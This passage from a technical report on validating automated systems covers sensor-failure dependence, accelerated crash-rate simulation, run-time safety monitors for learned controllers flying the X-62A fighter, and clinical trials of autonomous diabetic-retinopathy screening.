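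In a simple example, 1% of obstacles have an awkward shape, and each channel misses 5% of these but only 0.05% of the others. Each channel's overall miss rate is about 0.1%, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect the vote to fail 3 times in a million. But the vote fails on 0.7% of the awkward obstacles, which raises its overall failure rate to about 73 in a million. A Bayesian network that includes the obstacle's shape as a shared parent gives the correct figure, even if the channels' remaining errors are independent.

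The engineers therefore need to find the factors that matter. In one example, they tested four candidate factors on artificial data whose true pattern they knew. Changing one factor at a time over 100 runs did not show that the obstacle's angle mattered. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 runs, showed the effect, and gave estimates about a third more precise. The engineers keep even a weak factor in the model if it affects several channels, because it could make the channels fail together.

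They then draw random encounters from the network. In a simulation of 100,000 encounters with a half-blocked lane, the chance of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This one situation would have caused injuries at more than seven times the human rate for all situations combined. Complete misses by two independent channels could explain at most a fifth of this risk, since their probability was only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the risk came from higher speeds, at which all three channels detected the obstacle late and the car needed more room to stop. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may go than traffic in the next lane.

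This approach handles the causes that engineers have identified and measured. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes others that are easy to overlook. A software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the apparent positions of objects while every sensor appears to work normally. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

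The framework relies on engineering judgement for causes nobody has identified. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of dependence between failures is hard to estimate when there are so few failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that expert opinion is too weak a basis for assuming independence in the most critical software. BMW's example limit of one failure in two million encounters is less extreme than aviation's, but still too strict to check directly. BMW monitors its customers' cars for unexpected clusters of emergency stops and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. It says the system is performing as expected but publishes no failure counts, so outsiders cannot check the calculated risk against experience.

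### Making crashes common and correcting for it

The Michigan method estimates the crash rate by counting crashes, so nobody has to work out how often separate parts fail together. It addresses the other reason testing takes so long, which is that almost every trip is uneventful. If a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million, a developer needs about 100 million trips to see 100 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate with a standard error of 10%.

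Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then gives each occurrence less weight. Suppose x stands for everything the surrounding vehicles do on a trip. It has the probability P(x) in normal traffic and q(x) in the altered traffic. After n trips in the altered traffic, the estimate is:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

C is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. If the altered traffic raises the rate of every kind of crash by the same factor, taking the overall rate from one in a million to 1%, each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. Ten thousand trips then produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10,000, or one in a million. The standard error is again 10%, but with a ten-thousandth of the trips.

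The method goes badly wrong if the altered traffic doesn't make an important kind of crash more common. For example, half of all crashes might follow a vehicle cutting in and half might follow sudden braking ahead, while the altered traffic makes only the cut-ins more common. In 99.5% of batches of 10,000 trips, no braking crash would occur, and the estimate would be about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5%, one braking crash with a weight close to 1 would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The method would be statistically unbiased because the average over all batches would be correct, but almost every developer who used it would underestimate the risk.

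In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability, at each moment, that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All the other vehicles drive normally. Most moments on a trip are useless for training because no manoeuvre could cause a crash, so the researchers removed them from the training data. In one setting, they discarded 99.8% of the time steps.

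When the network learned from traffic it generated itself, it underestimated the crash rate, because it could never learn about a dangerous manoeuvre that it had stopped producing. The researchers corrected this by collecting training data from traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a hostile manoeuvre.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at a confidence level of 90%.

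| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

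For the first setting, the researchers checked the method by running 234 million tests in normal traffic. The crash rate, types of crash and impact speeds all agreed with the accelerated results within the precision of the experiment, which is good evidence that the weighting works.

The much larger speed-ups on the test tracks warrant more caution. In those tests, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware responded to virtual vehicles. With the full traffic model, the researchers would still have needed about 10,000 laps, so they used a simpler one. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests covered planning and control but could not reveal a failure to detect another vehicle.

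### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

A developer can also use trained traffic only to look for weaknesses. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest the car and rewarded it only for causing crashes. In one of the crashes it found, three vehicles boxed the car in. A developer can study such a case and improve the software, but the network was not trained to behave like real traffic, so its success rate does not indicate how often the car would crash on the road.

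Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance, keeps the search closer to reality by looking for the most likely path to a failure:

maximise P(u₁ | s₁) × P(u₂ | s₂) × … , provided that the sequence ends in a failure

Each u is a disturbance, such as another vehicle braking, and each s is the state in which it happens. The search favours a few plausible disturbances over a long series of unlikely ones, so its results are more useful to an engineer than arbitrary crashes.

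Even then, the overall failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely failure sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The total is about 10⁻⁹ if no other sequence leads to failure, but about 10⁻⁶ if a thousand others are about as likely. The results are still useful for importance sampling because they show which kinds of crash the altered traffic must include.

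### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a developer might try to predict the crash rate from them. Extreme-value methods do this by fitting a curve to the most dangerous encounters and extending it to the point of contact. One version starts by choosing a threshold, such as a gap of less than 1 metre between two vehicles. Let y be the amount by which the gap falls short of the threshold. For a high enough threshold, theory suggests that the shortfalls follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

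P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes the typical size of the shortfalls, and ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. A shortfall of 1 metre or more is a crash, because no gap is left.

If one trip in 1,000 includes a gap of less than 1 metre and σ is 0.2 metres, the predicted crash rate depends heavily on ξ.

| ξ | Predicted crashes per million trips |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
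| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0 (limiting case) | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could easily fit all four rows. The developer would need about 10,000 near misses to reduce the error to 0.01. A large fleet could feasibly record that many, and doing so would take much less driving than recording a similar number of crashes.

Collecting more near misses does not help predict crashes of a different kind. A car that regularly brakes too late will have many close calls from which to estimate its risk of collision. But if a car occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at all, it may have very few, because it does not brake in those cases, leaving no series of shrinking gaps to extrapolate from. The method is therefore more convincing for errors of distance and timing than for the complete detection failures that BMW's voting system is meant to prevent.

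### Checking the simulator against the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees with their model of normal traffic. They built the model from large recordings of human drivers collected in two University of Michigan programmes. It covers only road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not weather. If real drivers cut in dangerously close once in 10,000 lane changes and the model has them do it once in 30,000, the estimated rate of crashes from these cut-ins will be about a third of the true rate. Running more tests would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

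BMW's simulations have a similar weakness because their results depend on estimates of how often each situation arises. The engineers can repeat some simulated encounters with the actual vehicle to check how it responds, but this does not check the estimated frequencies.

Researchers are still working out what counts as a good check. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of such studies, compares scenes, sensing and control separately, and does not assume that a test with more physical parts provides stronger evidence. The Michigan track tests, for example, used a real car but left out its perception. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers who set a simulator's rainfall in millimetres per hour must also check that the simulated rain resembles real rain and affects perception in the same way. It cites a study that ran the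 same planning and control software in CARLA and on a real road, and compared signals such as steering angle and sideways error.

*Sim2Val* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to reduce the amount of road testing. The researchers selected events from real drives, including intersections, curves and stops. They replayed two seconds of each recording and then let the software drive in simulation for eight more. Measures such as lane-centring error and the distance to the nearest road user correlated highly with the real results. A developer can use this correlation to correct a small road test:

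corrected average = F − β(G₁ − G₂)

F is the average result on the road, G₁ is the simulated average for the same events, and G₂ is the simulated average for a much larger set. If the road test happened to contain easy events, G₁ will differ from G₂, and the formula adjusts F for the difference. With the best choice of β and plenty of simulation, the number of road tests needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by 81%.

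The correction has an advantage over importance sampling because its average still comes from real driving, so a poor simulator just saves fewer test miles. But the developer has to measure the correlation between simulated and real results for the outcome of interest. Lane-centring error can be measured on every drive, so a few hundred events are enough to compare the two averages. For crashes, the developer would first need a reasonable number of real crashes, and a simulator that reproduces lane-keeping well may still be wrong about how often the car crashes.

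## Learned controllers in a fighter jet: safety limits enforced in flight

BMW's engineers and the Michigan researchers try to establish before release how often a system will fail. A developer can also accept that a learned controller will sometimes be wrong and add a simpler mechanism that takes over before the error does harm, which engineers call run-time assurance. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let machine-learned controllers fly a real fighter jet, often changing the software between flights. It could hardly have justified this without an independent way to stop the controllers.

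### Twenty-one flights with safety pilots

The aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its learned controllers, called agents, came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. The agents started in simulation, where they won all five dogfights against human pilots. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. These wins were therefore no evidence that the agents could fly a real aircraft safely.

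The agents first flew the X-62A in early December 2022, as DARPA reported in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), and flew it again in April 2023. That September they spent two weeks in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, and engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air. An early flight was therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave on a later one, much as miles driven on older Waymo software are weak evidence about a new release.

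Two pilots in the cockpit could disengage the agent at any time, but Kohler reports that they never needed to during the dogfights. Officials declined to say how often the agents won. Even if none of the 21 flights had involved an intervention, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% per flight at 95% confidence.

The safety pilots also had very little time to intervene. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting, so a pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away would probably have acted too late.

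By December 2025, the Air Force was upgrading the aircraft's sensors and mission systems. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reported that the next tests would cover combat systems and cooperation with other aircraft. In April 2026, agents used live infrared sensor data to intercept other aircraft. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests of an agent from an outside supplier and of new safety rules meant to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users.

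By July 2026 an agent was also flying a standard F-16 in Florida. Engineers added a kit without changing the jet's core software, and a pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). The programme's manager said "many hard questions remain" about how far to trust AI in combat.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the dogfights, the safety pilots decided when an agent had become dangerous and were ready to fly the jet themselves. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, gives both jobs to software. A complex, unverified controller normally commands the vehicle. If a monitor detects that the vehicle is about to leave a safe region, a switch passes control to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify thoroughly. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control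 software had a backup controller based on the well-proven control laws of the 747.

The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. A developer can therefore replace the complex controller without repeating the whole argument, as long as the new one cannot move the vehicle faster or further than the monitor allows for. This suits a programme that changes thousands of lines of code between flights. ASTM F3269, an industry standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes the same arrangement for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by conventional means.

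US military testers also use run-time assurance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" that can steer a system under test into a fail-safe condition. Testers can then try more aggressive manoeuvres, with any algorithm that fits the interface. However, the system is more complicated to build and must do extra computing in flight, and the developer has to verify the monitor and backup. The guidebook also cautions that safety is harder to achieve when developers don't design the monitor in from the start.

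### How late the switch can act

A backup controller is useful only while it can still prevent the accident. The states from which it can do so form the recoverable set. Take a car approaching a wall at speed v, with a backup that does nothing but brake at a constant rate b. The car can still stop if its distance d from the wall satisfies:

d ≥ v² / (2b)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s², the limit is 40 metres. But the monitor has to switch earlier than that. If it checks only every T seconds, the unverified controller could spend the whole interval accelerating at its maximum rate, a. The monitor can leave that controller in charge only if the car would still be able to stop afterwards:

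d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

The table shows how the same car's switching distance grows as the engineers allow for more things that could go wrong. Each row includes the allowances in the rows above it.

| What the monitor allows for | Distance at which it must switch |
|---|---|
| Instant, perfect switching | 40.0 m |
| A check every 0.5 s, with acceleration of up to 2 m/s² in between | 54.4 m |
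| A distance sensor that can read 3 m too high | 57.4 m |
| A wet road that reduces braking to 3.5 m/s² | 76.3 m |

A competent controller might plan to start braking at 60 metres. The most cautious monitor would override it every time, even on a dry road where the controller would have stopped safely. The least cautious monitor would never interfere with it, but could also act too late to stop a bad controller. Uber chose the one-second braking delay seen in Tempe to avoid false alarms. The same delay would use up at least 20 metres in this example.

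A jet's boundary depends on speed, height, dive angle, roll, weight and the shape of the ground, whereas the boundary for a car and a wall depends on only two numbers. The monitor has to evaluate the jet's boundary many times a second. The guidebook describes defining such a boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

### The F-16's protection against hitting the ground

When the X-62A tests began, the Air Force already had a working example in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It started installing the system in its F-16s in 2014, mainly to protect pilots who become disoriented or black out in hard turns. Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the jet would take if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies this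 recovery and then gives control back to the pilot.

A jet diving at 30° and 250 m/s loses roughly 210 metres of height during such a recovery, and it loses another 125 metres if the recovery starts one second later. Acting earlier would have reduced the risk of hitting the ground, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have turned off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. It acts at nearly the last moment, later than an alert pilot would normally pull up.

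The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. One was a student who blacked out over Arizona in 2016. The system pulled the jet out of a steep dive. These rescues are strong evidence that the method works in service, but to calculate its failure rate, an assessor would also need the number of crashes that happened while the system was switched on and able to act.

Auto GCAS's safety record also comes from aircraft with human pilots, who seldom need rescuing, so a developer cannot assume it will hold for a learned controller that needs rescuing more often. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that pilots still have to watch the terrain and that Auto GCAS is only a backup. Suppose such a system fails to prevent a crash in 1% of emergencies. If pilots get into one emergency every 100,000 flight hours, the jets crash once every 10 million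 hours. If a learned controller caused an emergency every 100 hours, they would crash once every 10,000 hours.

### The risk that remains

An accident can still happen if the monitor misses an unsafe command, or if the switch works and the backup fails. For one hour of flight, the risk is approximately:

risk ≈ u × m + s × f

Here, u is the chance that the controller gives an unsafe command, m is the chance that the monitor misses it, s is the chance of a switch for any reason, and f is the chance that the backup fails after a switch. The figures below are invented. In the first row, the monitor switches in 10% of flight hours, and nine in ten of those switches are false alarms.

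| | u | m | s | f | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% | 20 |
| Half as many unsafe commands | 0.5% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 14.5 |
| Backup ten times as reliable | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.001% | 11 |
| Monitor misses a tenth as many, but switches more often | 1% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01% | 51 |

In the last row, the monitor catches more errors but the risk more than doubles, because the backup can fail each time a false alarm triggers it. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore had a safety reason, as well as a practical one, to avoid unnecessary interruptions.

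Component thresholds apply here to the monitor and the backup. Suppose the system had to meet civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour, with the risk split evenly between the two terms. With the values of u and s from the first row, the monitor could miss at most 5 in 100 million unsafe commands, and the backup could fail after at most 5 in a billion switches. No flight test could measure rates that low. But the monitor and backup are short, deterministic programs with a known function, so engineers can analyse them by conventional methods and sometimes prove them correct, which they can't do for the agent.

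Some of that advantage disappears if the monitor is also a learned component. The guidebook suggests machine learning as one way to detect anomalies in flight, but a learned monitor would no longer be purely deterministic, and someone would have to measure its error rate.

A proof about the monitor's program also does not cover the data the program receives. The value of m must be the chance that the monitor misses a command that is already unsafe, and the controller and monitor may be wrong for the same reason. If a tenth of the unsafe commands came from a faulty height reading that the monitor also used, m would be at least 10%, and the risk in the first row would rise from 20 accidents per million hours to about 1,000. TaxiNet's image check had a similar weakness because it used the network's own internal activity to judge the network. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises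 the US government, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. A situation that causes one aircraft's agent and monitor to fail could therefore do the same to every aircraft in the formation.

### Rules that cannot be drawn as a boundary

Auto GCAS enforces an unusually clear limit, because the ground is fixed and the Air Force has mapped it. Many of the things a military aircraft or submarine must not do are harder to specify.

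In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) discuss undersea vehicles, which may be out of contact for long periods, when no operator can step in. Military requirements mostly list what a system must do. Fasano and Silva argue that programmes also need "negative requirements", each of which forbids a behaviour and traces to a specific hazard, law or policy. They found no structured method in US defence procurement for writing, managing and testing such requirements.

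They propose putting the negative requirements in a separate program, the "sidecar", which runs beside the mission software and blocks forbidden actions. Ideally, a different contractor would develop it, so that the company trying to improve mission performance could not also relax the limits. Engineers would retest the mission software against the same prohibitions each time they retrained it.

Some of Fasano and Silva's examples would work well in a Simplex monitor, such as keeping a vehicle out of a restricted area drawn on a chart, or aborting its mission when a sensor's signal falls below a set level. But they also want the sidecar to enforce rules of engagement and ethical limits, which is much less convincing. A rule might allow an attack only on a vessel that has shown hostile intent. To enforce it, the sidecar would have to recognise a vessel and assess its intent, which is at least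 as hard as the task of the software it supervises. If it relied on the mission software to identify the vessel, it would approve an attack on any fishing boat that the software had mistaken for a warship. The thesis is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested the design on a real vehicle.

A simple prohibition can still reduce the harm from poor judgement. Commanders can forbid all attacks outside a certain area or without a human's approval, and a monitor can enforce both rules. But the vehicle will then sometimes hold back when a person would have acted. There is also not always a safe backup. A test aircraft over California can break off and fly level, but doing so in combat could get it shot down.

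### From pass marks to tasks

US military programmes have traditionally set a threshold and an objective for each important measure of performance. The threshold is the required value, and the objective is a better value that the military would like to reach if the cost is reasonable. For example, a drone might have a threshold of 10 hours of flight and an objective of 14. Developmental testers check whether the system meets its specifications, and operational testers then check whether ordinary units can carry out their missions with it.

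This works for endurance, but the guidebook describes what can go wrong when engineers specify autonomous behaviour. In its example, a robot arm has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. The engineers write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool", but the tool is an object, so the arm cannot meet both requirements. Any list of objects to avoid will be incomplete, and a specification without that detail gives the developer too little guidance and the tester nothing to check.

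The guidebook also warns that a complete system can fail even when all its components are "fully functioning". *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that measurements of the whole system may not correlate directly with performance in operations. It recommends that developers, testers and operators keep revising the metrics together as the design and the mission change.

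The guidebook's alternative is task-based certification. Testers break a mission into tasks, test the system on each one in realistic scenarios, and measure its accuracy, time and safety. They can certify the system for a few tasks at first and add others later, much as a human pilot gains qualifications. Testers still need pass marks, but they apply them to the complete system's behaviour. The guidebook acknowledges that realistic scenarios are slow to develop and that judging complex decisions is partly subjective. Passing one task is also weak evidence that the system can do a different one, so a drone certified to patrol a coast would need new tests before it escorted a fighter.

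### Too few testers and outdated ranges

According to the guidebook, weather, terrain, other traffic, friendly forces and enemy action can easily combine into billions or trillions of scenarios. Simulation is the only way to cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Even at 1,000 scenarios a second, a trillion would take about 32 years, so testers would need much more computing power or a good way of choosing which scenarios to run. The guidebook recommends large-scale simulation but says that realistic tools for testing autonomy do not exist yet or are at an early stage. Realistic opponents are especially hard to model because other countries hide their plans and capabilities.

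The Defense Department's test ranges have similar problems. Their equipment dates from an era of conventional systems, and they lack the software, computing power and data storage to evaluate autonomous ones. Individual programmes have built most of the specialised tools for their own use, so others may have to pay to build them again. CNAS recommends that the department provide common, validated simulation tools to its testers and contractors.

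The guidebook also says that experienced military testers often know little about autonomy, while AI specialists often know little about military testing. Tests can then miss faults that appear only when software, hardware and operators work together. Government testers may also be unable to get the data they need, because suppliers can claim it as proprietary. CNAS wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI".

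CNAS also argues that the department should adapt its test-safety policies to uncrewed aircraft, since a crash would not kill a pilot. Testers could then accept more risk and learn faster, at least over an empty range. But DARPA intends the X-62A and F-16 work to lead to uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside piloted fighters. These will have no safety pilot, so their monitors and backups will have to disengage the agent, including in situations where nobody has yet worked out what the limit should be.

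## An autonomous eye-disease test: approved on two thresholds, then used in clinics

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. IDx-DR reaches its result without a clinician looking at the retinal photographs, whereas every agent that flew the X-62A had a pilot aboard who could overrule it. The FDA relied mainly on two accuracy figures, each with a threshold fixed in advance. But the test can save a patient's sight only if the clinic takes usable photographs and the patient then sees a specialist.

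### Nine hundred patients and two thresholds

Diabetic retinopathy causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR is meant for primary care offices, which these patients already visit. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one algorithm checks whether they are clear enough. A second algorithm looks for particular kinds of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and combines its findings to report whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

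Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). IDx, which makes the system, funded the trial. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After each test, a professional photographer took wider images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them without seeing IDx-DR's result. The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags (the same as a detector's recall), and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

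| | Threshold | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with readable images | 80% (usability target) | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The statistical test was less strict than the thresholds suggest, because it only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%. With 198 diseased patients, a measured sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to pass. The measured sensitivity was above the 85% threshold, but its confidence interval extends well below it, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%.

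The result also depends on how we count the 33 patients whose images the software could not read, ten of whom had the disease. Sensitivity falls to 83%, below the threshold, if those ten count as misses, and rises to 88% if they count as referrals. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so the higher figure is right only if the patients actually attend their follow-up.

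Neither threshold gives more weight to more harmful errors, but most of the misses were in milder cases. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, but it missed 3 of the 19 whose depth scans revealed swelling at the centre of the retina.

The FDA accepted the risk of misses partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings offer another chance to find it. But if IDx-DR misses someone today, it would probably miss the same person tomorrow. In a separate study, 24 people took the test ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. Two screenings in a row would therefore probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases (0.128²) expected if their errors were independent. Screening again a year later should help mainly when the disease has become severe enough to be easier to see.

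### What fixed thresholds do well

Thresholds set before a trial are hard to change once the results are in. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results. Nobody analysed the data partway through. The researchers started recruiting more high-risk patients during the trial, but they followed a rule written beforehand, and the statistician who triggered it had not seen any results.

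The thresholds and patient counts are also public, so outsiders can redo the calculations and compare products. Innolitics lists the criteria for a rival system, AEYE, which were stricter in one respect because they required the lower bound of the confidence interval to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. AEYE met both criteria with one photograph per eye but missed the specificity criterion with two, when its lower bound was 85.2%. IDx-DR's observed results fell just short of both criteria, with lower bounds of 81.1% for sensitivity and 86.5% for specificity, although its specificity would pass after correction for the recruitment of high-risk patients.

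Such comparisons are rough because each trial has its own patients and reference gradings. Testing every system on the same images would be better, but it requires the makers' cooperation. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a test on 2,068 photographs from Tanzania. The researchers identified 26 systems, but only four met the criteria and had makers who took part and allowed open publication of the results.

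IDx-DR's thresholds were more informative than most component metrics because the trial tested the software together with its camera and novice operators. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test, about ten points higher than IDx-DR's in the trial clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lower quality of the operators' images and partly to the trial's more demanding reference standard. But the trial ended when the test gave its result, so neither threshold reflects what patients did afterwards.

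### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google developed a separate system for the same disease. When Google's researchers began to study it in Thai clinics, it had a European CE mark, which was also valid in Thailand, but no FDA clearance. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and a reply could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give a result within ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

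Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. The nurses thought some of these trips were unnecessary. Slow internet caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

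The software was working as designed. Google had set it to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. A stricter quality limit generally improves the accuracy figure, because the software answers only the easier cases, but it also sends more people elsewhere. A regulator who looked only at sensitivity and specificity would see the improved accuracy but not the additional people sent elsewhere.

Time and staffing also affect how many images are readable. In the IDx-DR trial, about 35% of patients needed at least one retry, and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils, which could take half an hour to work. With these steps, only 4% of patients were left without a result. A nurse with dozens of patients an hour would hardly have time for them.

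Google's researchers changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review unreadable images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient whose images were unreadable. This reduced unnecessary travel without any change to the software. The test also let nurses tell patients about a positive result immediately and refer them sooner.

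*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked each image, and the specificities were almost identical. However, the clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. At that rate, Thailand's goal of screening 60% of its diabetic patients each year would produce about 850,000 referrals, or more than 4,000 for each retina specialist if they had to see them all.

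### From a correct result to an eye clinic

More recent trials have measured whether patients get examined and attend follow-up appointments. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) describe the ACCESS trial in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They offered some young people an autonomous AI test during a diabetes appointment and gave the others a conventional referral. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which now sells IDx-DR as LumineticsCore. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the control group. Even a perfect specialist could have found at most about 22% of the disease in the control group, because the other patients were not examined.

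Among those with an abnormal AI result, 64% went on to see an eye-care provider, again compared with 22% of the control group. This comparison is less clear because the 22% is the same figure as before, so it seems to cover the whole control group, most of whom had no reason to think anything was wrong.

A trial in Rwanda separated the effect of a fast result from the effect of accuracy. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that AI screening identified 275 of 827 patients for referral. The researchers then randomly assigned those 275 to get their results immediately or wait for a human grader. Of those who got their results immediately, 51.5% attended the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but better detection could not explain it because the same software had selected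 both groups.

Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues included follow-up in the main outcome of a larger trial. According to the protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2024), they would randomise 2,364 people and count how many of those who truly had referable disease attended the eye clinic within eight weeks, so a missed diagnosis and a missed appointment would both count as failures. The trial was published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2026. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that Tanzania's health ministry has committed to using AI screening in several regions.

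We can combine the separate steps into a rough estimate of how many diseased patients who take the test reach an eye clinic because of it:

share reaching care = readable images × sensitivity × attendance

The 2025 meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a study of IDx-DR in which 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) attended follow-up, compared with 14 of 117 in the comparison group. The first row below combines the 35.5% follow-up rate with the accuracy and readability from the 2018 trial. Each other row changes one value.

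| | Readable | Sensitivity | Attendance | Reach care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR studies | 96.1% | 87.2% | 35.5% | 29.7% |
| Sensitivity from the laboratory test | 96.1% | 97% | 35.5% | 33.1% |
| A fifth of patients unreadable (assumed) | 80% | 87.2% | 35.5% | 24.8% |
| Attendance from Rwanda | 96.1% | 87.2% | 51.5% | 43.2% |

Raising the sensitivity by ten points brings only about 3% more of the diseased patients into care, and even a perfect test would bring in at most 35.5% of them unless attendance improved. The figures come from different populations, so comparing the rows is more useful than any single result.

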